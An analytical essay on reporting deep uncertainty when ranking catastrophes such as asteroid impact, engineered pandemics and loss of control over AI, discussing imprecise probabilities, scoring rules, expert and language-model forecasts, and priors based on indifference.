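# How AI advisors should report deep uncertainty when asked to rank catastrophes

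## Ranking catastrophes when the evidence is poor

People ask AI systems which global catastrophe is most likely this century, or which one most deserves money and attention. An AI advisor is a language model whose answer someone uses to help make a decision. The evidence for such answers is much better for some catastrophes than for others. Astronomers have worked out the paths of most large asteroids, but nobody has observed a world in which people have lost control of their machines, and informed people's estimates of the chance of it differ by a factor of hundreds.

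Suppose a grant-maker asks an AI advisor to rank three catastrophes by their chance of happening this century, and the evidence supports nothing narrower than the following ranges.

| | Catastrophe | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A large asteroid impact | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 2 |
| B | An engineered pandemic | 0.002 | 0.03 | 15 |
| C | Permanent loss of control over AI | 0.001 | 0.25 | 250 |

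The example is invented, but the two ends of C's range match real estimates. They are the probabilities that a "skeptic" group and a "concerned" group gave for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, as quoted by Lohn (2026) in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each group had 11 members, and the institute recruited them in 2023 because they disagreed. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions.

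A and B are at least close to published figures. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a 1 in 120,000 chance (about 0.000008) that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits Earth in the coming century, so A stands for a larger and rarer asteroid. Estimates in the same review of the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen range from "extremely low" to philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 30.

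A ranks last on any reading of the evidence, because its highest probability is 1/500 of C's lowest and 1/1,000 of B's lowest. B and C are harder to rank because C's range contains all of B's. C's probability could be as low as half of B's lowest figure or as high as eight times B's highest.

### Deep uncertainty

The grant-maker faces deep uncertainty about C, which means the evidence does not settle which probabilities to use, or even which outcomes to list. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, from 1961, is the usual simple example. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

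Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. For someone who wants the highest expected winnings, the first preference requires r > b, and the second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No set of probabilities satisfies both, so people who choose this way are treating an unknown probability differently from a known one.

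Whether they are right to do so is disputed. In some experiments the pattern is less common than its fame suggests, and the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute it to a reasonable suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. But the dispute is about how to choose, and both sides can accept that the description of the urn fixes the probability of red and only puts limits on the probability of blue.

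Asteroids are close to the red marbles and loss of control over AI is close to the blue ones. But the urn understates the uncertainty about AI, because anyone betting on it knows which colours are possible and how many marbles there are. A closer comparison is a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how probable it is that toothpaste comes next. There is no agreed list of possible items over which to spread the probability.

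### Amount and balance, randomness and ignorance

A single probability shows the balance of the evidence, meaning how far it favours one answer over another, but not the amount. John Maynard Keynes drew this distinction in 1921. Suppose you have watched one coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and know nothing about a second coin. For both, 0.5 is a natural probability of heads on the next toss.

The difference appears when new evidence comes in. If someone starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, one more head moves their probability for the first coin from 0.5 to about 0.505, while one head moves their probability for the second from 0.5 to 0.667. Defenders of single probabilities cite this difference in resilience as proof that their theory can represent the amount of evidence. It can, but only in how the probability would change with further evidence, which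 a reader can't see from "0.5" alone.

A range can be wide because there is little evidence or because the evidence conflicts, so its width doesn't measure how much evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses tell you that a coin is biased, one towards heads and the other towards tails, you have more evidence than before but still can't give a narrow range. C's range is probably wide for both reasons, since there is little direct evidence and people weigh the same indirect arguments very differently.

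Lohn illustrates the difference between randomness and ignorance with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides alone, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance is between 1/6 and 4/6. Evidence theory calls these bounds Belief and Plausibility. Turning the die over would remove your ignorance of the hidden sides, but the roll would still be random.

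Asteroid surveys have reduced our ignorance by identifying the trajectories of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which is why A's range is narrow. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates for AI, and that new studies have only begun to convert it into measurable randomness. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, robust probabilities of extinction are hard to get because some of the events are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and many scenarios involve several interacting risks. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, go further and call the quantification of such risks speculative.

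### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is a good test of whether someone's probabilities for everyday forecasts deserve trust. It measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about a tenth occur. The Brier score grades a single forecast as (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

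Suppose one forecaster gives C a probability of 0.25 and another gives it 0.001. If the century passes without a loss of control, the first scores 0.0625 and the second 0.000001. If control is lost, the first scores 0.5625 and the second about 0.998.

A forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Lower scores are better, and this expression is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters expect the best score when they state the probability they believe. A grading rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

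None of this helps the grant-maker much with C. The event will either happen or not, decades after the grant, and a single outcome cannot show whether 0.25 or 0.001 was the well-calibrated figure. Checking the calibration of 0.001 forecasts would take thousands of comparable events. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. When the event does not happen, the scores for forecasts of 0.001 and 0.000001 differ by about one millionth of a point, although one probability is a thousand times the other.

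### How far informed people disagree

With no track record to consult, an AI advisor has to rely on people's arguments and guesses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the same question to 241 language models and calculated that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, a much wider range than C's.

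The wording also affected the answers. A second set of researchers gave a probability that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. This was higher than the median for the first question, even though a special case can't be more probable than the general one. No respondent saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result is a reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%. Grace and colleagues also mention a far larger effect in another study, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included example odds of rare events. They suspect that AI researchers are less suggestible. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part.

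The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, gave 80 superforecasters and 89 experts months to write out their reasons and argue with each other, whereas surveys collect quick answers. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The totals in the table come from the institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the AI figures from a later post that Hadshar wrote with the institute, and the specialists' figure for nuclear extinction from a reader's comment under the announcement.

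| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The two groups are furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points, as the institute says. But the ratio between their estimates is almost as large for nuclear extinction as for AI extinction, so the disagreement is not limited to AI. Participants who gave high figures for one risk also tended to give high figures for the others, which suggests some general difference in outlook.

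Anyone who wants a ranking needs the order of the risks more than their exact probabilities, but the order also depends on how severe an event has to be to count. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) was more likely than an AI catastrophe (2.13%), but they thought extinction from AI (0.38%) was much more likely than extinction from nuclear war (0.074%). An AI advisor that ranks "nuclear war" against "AI" without stating the severity could defend either order with the same forecasts.

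The superforecasters and Ord also rank engineered pathogens and nuclear war in opposite orders. The superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. In Ord's estimates, which Hadshar lists alongside theirs, a catastrophe from an engineered pandemic is 33 times as likely as one from nuclear war. Ord was estimating something broader, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120, but that probably does not explain so large a reversal.

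Medians also hide most of the spread between individuals. In a comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a reader calculates that the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views over months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence when the prospect of an embarrassing result is remote enough. Recruitment may also have contributed, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

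The forecasters' record on nearer questions gives little reason to trust one group over the other on long-term risks. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their view of the long-term risks. The experts' better showing on AI benchmarks should therefore not be taken as support for their 3% estimate.

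Even if experts fully agreed, a lot of uncertainty would remain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which collects monthly forecasts about AI from 339 experts, attributes roughly half of the total variance to disagreement among the experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

Experts disagree even when they are asked only for priorities, not numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three AI risks that most concerned them from a list of 24. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked any given risk. Only 26.8% picked the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. Concern also matched severity only loosely, with overreliance on AI ranking eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. A grant-maker who asks which catastrophe "deserves attention" is therefore asking a different question from which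 is most probable, and an advisor has to settle which one it is answering.

### The forms an answer can take

An AI advisor with the evidence on A, B and C could reply in any of these ways, or combine some of them:

- It could give all three the same probability, on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities which the evidence does not tell apart get equal probability.
- It could state a single number for each, such as 0.016 for B, the midpoint of B's range.
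- It could give a probability range for each, such as 0.001 to 0.25 for C, as a summary of the credal set, the set of all probability distributions that the evidence leaves open.
- It could use a verbal probability, and call B "unlikely" and A "extremely unlikely".
- It could offer a partial ranking, which puts A last and leaves B and C unranked.
- It could abstain, which means declining to give the probabilities or the ranking, with or without saying why.

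## What language models answer, and how far their probabilities can be trusted

Someone who presses an AI advisor for the probability of an AI catastrophe will probably get a figure near 10%. That was the median answer when Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points among the models and 23.0 among the researchers.

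### How the models answered

Kauk ran the survey on 6 November 2026. Each model received a single message and had no web access. It had to give its best estimate as a number between 0 and 1, a 90% interval for that probability, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short justification, all in a fixed data format with no other text. Kauk repeated every query five times at each of the model's reasoning settings, from none to maximum. The 3,330 calls cost about $35, and 96.7% of them produced a valid answer. Most of the others were technical failures, and at most 40 replies were refusals.

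A single answer was a noisy measure of a model's typical answer. Lasting differences between models and settings accounted for only 54% of the variation among single answers, and the rest came from the same model answering the same question differently on repeated runs. Someone who asks once and gets 8% could well get 12% on a second try. Averaging five runs raised the share due to lasting differences to 85%, and Kauk analysed those averages.

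Newer models agree with each other more closely than older ones do. The standard deviation of their estimates was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released from then on. The newer models' estimates were no higher, but their intervals had higher upper ends.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to 13.2% for models priced at $16. The upper bound rose more steeply than the estimate, and the lower bound hardly changed. Price is a rough stand-in for capability, so more capable models may give higher risk estimates, but this is only an association.

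Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate but widened the interval, mostly by raising the upper bound. That bound was 1.5 points lower without reasoning than with medium reasoning, and 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting than at medium.

In 88% of answers at default settings, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, which makes their figures relevant to catastrophe C in the grant-maker's example. An estimate of 0.10 for C would settle the ranking, because B's highest probability is 0.03. Even the 3.5% near the bottom of the models' answers is above that. So nearly all of these models would have to put C first, whichever figure in B's range they used, although the evidence allows C to be as low as 0.001. (The comparison is rough. The survey question has no deadline, while C has to happen this century.)

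The survey format also required a best estimate, so the models could not answer only "somewhere between 0.1% and 25%, and I can't narrow it down." The survey therefore can't show how often they would have given just a range or declined to answer. Kauk used one English prompt, and other wordings might have produced other numbers.

Kauk asked about AI alone, and there seems to be no formal study in which language models rank several catastrophes. The closest is an informal poll by Opper, an AI vendor, in which a handful of models debated whether nuclear war, epidemics or natural disasters are most likely to cause human extinction. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 argued for nuclear war, and Grok 4.3 for natural disasters. Another model still chose epidemics after reading the others' arguments, reasoning that isolated groups of people would survive a nuclear winter. This is weak evidence, but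 it is a reason not to assume that models that agree on one much-discussed number would also agree on a ranking.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

If 241 models had reached 10% independently, their agreement would be strong evidence. Suppose each answer is the truth plus an error, all the errors have the same variance, and any two of them have correlation r. The average of n answers is then as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, the 241 models are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding another thousand would not raise that number above two. Nobody can measure r for estimates of extinction, because that would require knowing the true probability.

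It is probably high, because the models learned from much of the same text, which may well have included the survey question and its published answers. 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have been based on such sources without mentioning them. Kauk concludes that the 10% is unlikely to be an independent judgment and is plausibly an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train models to behave. The figure lies between the AI researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%, as one would expect of such an average.

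Kauk leaves open another explanation, that recent models base their estimates partly on information about their own abilities. The higher figures from expensive models are consistent with this, but also with several more mundane explanations. One test would be to train a model without the published estimates and see whether it still gives an estimate of 10%.

Language models' estimates also resemble human averages in the narrower field of cybersecurity risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models simulated experts and estimated the factors that determine the risk from ransomware. On factors expressed as probabilities, their estimates differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average and by 15% at most. This may be real agreement, or the simulated experts may differ less from one another than real experts do. The models were also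 less consistent than the human experts in how they expressed uncertainty. The human experts' estimates implied that risk rises steadily as tasks get harder, while the models' estimates implied that it sometimes falls.

Showing a model other people's forecasts can reduce what its own answer adds to them. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four older open models on 4,974 questions with known answers, for which a market, a crowd or a statistical model had already supplied a forecast. The best of the four had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, yet combining the models' answers with those forecasts improved them by 3.4%. Giving the models the existing forecast before they answered cut the possible gain from combining by about half. If training on published estimates has a similar effect, a model's 10% adds little to a survey the grant-maker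 could read directly.

### Models against expert forecasters

Language models now do about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that have since been answered. This is recent, so assessments of their forecasting from before 2025 are mostly out of date. Even in 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best models still could not compete with the best people. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), when AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition. He has been working with a company that builds such agents.

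The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions are a harder test of judgment than the benchmark's others, which it generates from data series such as share prices.

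The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, though, and extrapolates from them to compare superforecasters with language models on later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects to comparing improving models with a fixed human baseline. The company has a commercial interest, but the institute itself says that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

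Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants could see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 scored worse on these questions than they would have by repeating the price they were given. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the forecasters, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price.

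Metaculus, a forecasting platform, offers a more direct comparison because it hides its professional forecasters' answers from the bots. Its head-to-head score for a question that resolves "yes" is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the bot team's probability and h is the human team's. Zero means a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots scored −20.03 as a team, roughly what they would get by giving each actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. The score was −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best.

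These results are mostly about specialised systems that search for news and combine several models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind them. Access to information also matters. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 to agents built on eight recent models, and let them read only what was public by then. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. The best agent with search removed about 31% of that error, compared with about 19% for the best model without search. Kauk's models also had no search.

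With search, the leading agents matched the market consensus on the 54 questions that had one. But on about a quarter of all the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5. Wang and colleagues found recurring mistakes in the agents' research, including following a public consensus that proved wrong. The same mistake could easily affect answers about extinction.

The questions in these benchmarks are also unlike the grant-maker's. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026, and typical ones asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Alexander points to two kinds of question where success on the benchmarks may not carry over. The first is conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to a risk if someone funded a particular project. Around 2025 the Forecasting Research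 Institute found that models were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and nobody has yet measured how much that gap has narrowed. The second is AI progress, which both people and models keep underestimating. In the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and by November it had solved one. Both kinds matter to the grant-maker, who wants to know what a grant would change and is considering catastrophe C, which depends on how fast AI advances.

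### Where more capable models forecast worse

Benchmarks of yes/no questions can also miss large errors. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for whole distributions instead of single probabilities. For a quantity such as the number of measles cases in 20 weeks, each model estimated the five values that the outcome had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below.

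They graded these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For any one value of z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most z?" The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible threshold. It is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better.

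A Brier score at one threshold doesn't depend on how far above the threshold a forecaster puts the probability. Suppose two forecasters each give a 90% chance of exactly 100 measles cases. The first puts the remaining 10% on 200 cases and the second puts it on 10,000. Both therefore answer 10% to the question "Will there be more than 150 cases?" If there turn out to be 100 cases, both get a Brier score of 0.01. But the first gets a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the second gets 0.01 × 9,900 = 99.

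Merrill and colleagues ranked up to 30 models by capability, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared this ranking with the models' ranking by forecasting accuracy. In the table, +1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

| What the models forecast | Score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated world, shortest horizon | CRPS | +0.67 |
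| Simulated world, longest horizon | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Simulated world, yes/no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Simulated epidemics | CRPS | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with the same kind of fall | CRPS | +0.61 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | CRPS | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | CRPS | −0.41 |

The simulated world is Freeciv, a strategy game in which AI players build empires that sometimes collapse. The games were new, so nobody could have learned the outcomes in advance. More capable models forecast the near future better and the distant future worse. Four of the six quantities in the game, such as treasury and territory, often decline. For those four at the longest horizon, the correlation with capability was −0.50 for the CRPS and +0.50 for Brier scores calculated from the same kind of five-value forecasts, so the choice of score reversed the conclusion.

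In each simulated epidemic, cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down, and the models were given only the first 60 steps of the rise. More capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further. Their low values were about the same as those of weaker models, but their high values rose with the trend and ended up far above the outcome. When growth was linear and followed by the same kind of fall, the more capable models forecast better, as usual, so the errors seem to come from accelerating growth that may suddenly stop.

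The measles data are the best evidence that this happens outside simulations. They cover 1,339 series of weekly cases in US states from 1928 to 1962, and Merrill and colleagues did not select seasons for their dramatic peaks. The high values from more capable models were closer to the truth in severe seasons but much too high in mild ones, which were more common. The Brier score at a single threshold did not decline with capability. Results were similar for COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation, but for these the researchers had chosen periods in which a trend was known to have broken. Influenza, which grows less explosively, did not show the effect.

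Telling the models what they were forecasting helped in some cases. Adding one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease moved the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08 for the same models. Naming the country and start date turned the COVID-19 correlation positive. Naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, its output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its forecasts still followed the trend, and its median values were about seven million times too high.

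Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in the comparison, and the late-2026 models may do better. The results also do not apply directly to catastrophe C, which is a single event rather than a quantity that someone can plot. They do weaken the argument that the higher estimates from expensive models in Kauk's survey must be better informed because those models are more capable. Greater capability can also lead a model to extend a trend too far. It is impossible to tell from the estimates alone whether that has happened with AI risk.

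### Why a good record says little about rare events

Even a perfect benchmark of everyday questions would reveal little about how well a model judges very small probabilities. The expected Brier score for stating p when the true chance is q equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. When the true chance is 0.001 and the forecaster says 0.01, the penalty is 0.009², or 0.000081.

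Under the Brier score, which averages squared errors, saying 0.01 when the true chance is 0.001 adds only 0.000081 to the expected penalty. Saying 0.6 when the true chance is 0.7 adds 0.01, more than 120 times as much. A model could therefore overstate the probability of every rare catastrophe tenfold and still rank first on a leaderboard by being slightly better on elections and share prices. A grant-maker who multiplied one of those probabilities by the number of deaths would overestimate the expected deaths tenfold.

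Some other scoring rules are more sensitive to small probabilities. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this rule, the tenfold overstatement adds about 0.0067 to the expected penalty, and the mistake of 0.6 for 0.7 adds about 0.022, only about three times as much. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces proper scoring rules designed for probabilities as small as one in a billion, which can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently. But the events it considers are harmful outputs of a language model. Forecasts of events in the world still can't be scored until the outcomes are known, even with a more sensitive rule.

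If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.001, about 300 comparable cases would have to pass without one before an estimate of 0.01 began to look implausible, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI, those cases would be something like 300 separate centuries, and an event without precedent has no record to check an estimate against.

The same obstacle limits training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model on about 52,000 questions they generated from news articles, rewarding it for correct answers and well-judged probabilities. Its calibration improved, including on other benchmarks on different subjects. This is encouraging, and some of the skill may extend to rarer events. But all the training and benchmark questions had known answers, and nobody can check in the same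 way whether the model's estimates of the probability of extinction improved too.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Without a record of outcomes, an estimate for a rare catastrophe depends entirely on the argument behind it, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the probability *on the assumption that its argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that the reader needs is

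P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the probability of catastrophe, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

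A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give drugs, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Even a correct calculation can rest on an unsuitable model or a mistaken theory. Ord and colleagues therefore multiply three probabilities to get the chance that an argument is sound. These are the chance that the theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, and the chance that the calculation is correct. If each is 99%, the chance of at least one flaw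 is about 3%.

When an argument yields a probability of one in a billion, allowing for mistakes in the argument pushes the estimate up, because almost any other value would be higher. For moderate probabilities, the mistake could have been in either direction, so allowing for it makes the estimate less certain but not higher.

In the grant-maker's example, the correction matters most for the asteroid. Suppose A's range of 0.000001 to 0.000002 comes from a calculation that leaves out the chance that it is flawed. If the chance of a flaw and the chance of an impact given a flaw are again both 1 in 1,000, the range becomes roughly 0.000002 to 0.000003, and A still ranks last. For A to reach C's lowest probability, 0.001, there would have to be something like a 10% chance that the calculation is flawed and a 1% chance of an impact if it is. A 10% chance of a flaw is conceivable, but a 1% chance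 of an impact is hard to believe, given how rarely asteroids of that size have hit the Earth.

The formula shows that a single estimate of 0.10 for C still leaves a wide range of probabilities. Suppose the estimate comes from an argument that has an even chance of being sound. If the argument is unsound, only C's original range of 0.001 to 0.25 remains, so P(X) lies between 0.05 + 0.0005 and 0.05 + 0.125, or roughly 0.05 to 0.18. The even chance is itself a guess, and a lower chance would widen the range. An AI advisor that repeats a published estimate gives only P(X | A), and it may also have misread the source.

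A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce the chance of error, though never to zero, because both arguments would have to be flawed for the conclusion to lose its support. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Asking a second language model rarely has this effect. If both models rely on the same survey and the same published arguments, one flaw in those sources can make both answers wrong.

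## Giving every catastrophe the same probability

An AI advisor that distrusts its own estimates can apply the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Laplace and other early writers on probability thought the principle too obvious to name, and Keynes gave it its present name in 1921. Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, calls it intuitively plausible but says that many philosophers reject it because it leads to paradoxes.

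### The case for equal probabilities

Suppose a prize is in one of three sealed envelopes, and someone has shuffled them. If you swap the labels on two envelopes, nothing you know about them changes, so your probabilities shouldn't change either. Only a probability of one third for each envelope stays the same whichever two labels you swap. Giving the second envelope a half adds an opinion that the evidence doesn't support.

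The maximum-entropy rule extends this to cases where you know something. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and it is larger the more evenly they are spread. It is 1.585 for three equal probabilities and 1.5 for a half and two quarters. The rule is to take everything you know as a constraint and choose the probabilities with the highest entropy that satisfy it. If you know only the list of possibilities, this gives equal probabilities. If you knew that 45 of the 90 marbles in Ellsberg's urn were red, it would give red a half and split the rest equally between blue and yellow.

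Another argument for equal probabilities is caution, because answering 0.5 to a yes/no question guarantees the same Brier score whatever happens, while any other number risks a worse one. Equal probabilities are also useful in practice because they are always available, and a grant-maker has to divide the budget somehow.

These arguments are strongest for someone who knows nothing, but the grant-maker knows the ranges for A, B and C. The entropy of a yes/no event rises as its probability approaches 0.5. All three ranges lie below 0.5, so maximizing entropy means using the top of each, which is 0.000002 for the asteroid, 0.03 for the pandemic and 0.25 for loss of control over AI. The rule is supposed to add no opinion, yet for C it gives the "concerned" group's estimate. It also ranks C first because the top of C's range is the highest. If new evidence lowered that top to 0.02, C would drop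 below B, even if the bottom of C's range stayed the same.

### Four meanings of "a uniform prior"

A prior is a probability that someone holds before considering a particular piece of evidence. An AI advisor that claims to have "a uniform prior over catastrophes" could mean any of four things, which lead to very different numbers.

Giving every catastrophe the same probability could mean giving each a 50% chance of happening this century. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. With ten independent catastrophes, it is 99.9%. Even without independence, the chance of at least one can't be below 50%, since each catastrophe alone has that chance. The highest probabilities in the grant-maker's table imply only about 27%. For the asteroid, 50% is 250,000 times the top of the range. Some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean "no idea", but anyone who uses the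 number in a calculation will get these results.

Giving every catastrophe the same probability could mean assuming that exactly one of the three happens and giving each a share of a third. But these shares depend on how the advisor groups the catastrophes. If it lists accidental and deliberate releases of an engineered pandemic separately, there are four possibilities with a quarter each, and the pandemic's total share rises to a half. If it instead sorts the catastrophes into "natural" and "man-made", the asteroid gets a half. All of these shares for the asteroid are also inconsistent with the ranges. If the three events are independent, the asteroid's share (A) is at most about 0.07%, while C's could be anywhere from 3% to 99%.

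It could mean that C has some unknown probability between 0.001 and 0.25, and that every value in this range is equally likely. The average is then 0.126. But "equally likely" depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the probability is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, and the average is (0.25 − 0.001) / ln(0.25 / 0.001), or 0.045. A third option is to treat every average wait for the event as equally likely. If the chance stays the same from one century to the next, the average wait in centuries is 1 divided by the probability, which for C ranges from 4 to 1,000 centuries.

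| Scale with an even spread | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C | Chance that C is more probable than B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0000015 | 0.016 | 0.126 | 94% |
| Logarithm of the probability | 0.0000014 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 63% |
| Average wait | 0.0000014 | 0.0058 | 0.0055 | 26% |

The last column treats the unknown probabilities of B and C as independent. With the same evidence, an advisor could be 94% confident that C is more probable than B, or think the opposite is more likely. A's average hardly changes with the scale because its range is narrow. The choice of scale matters most where the evidence is poorest, which is also where someone would most want a rule to fall back on.

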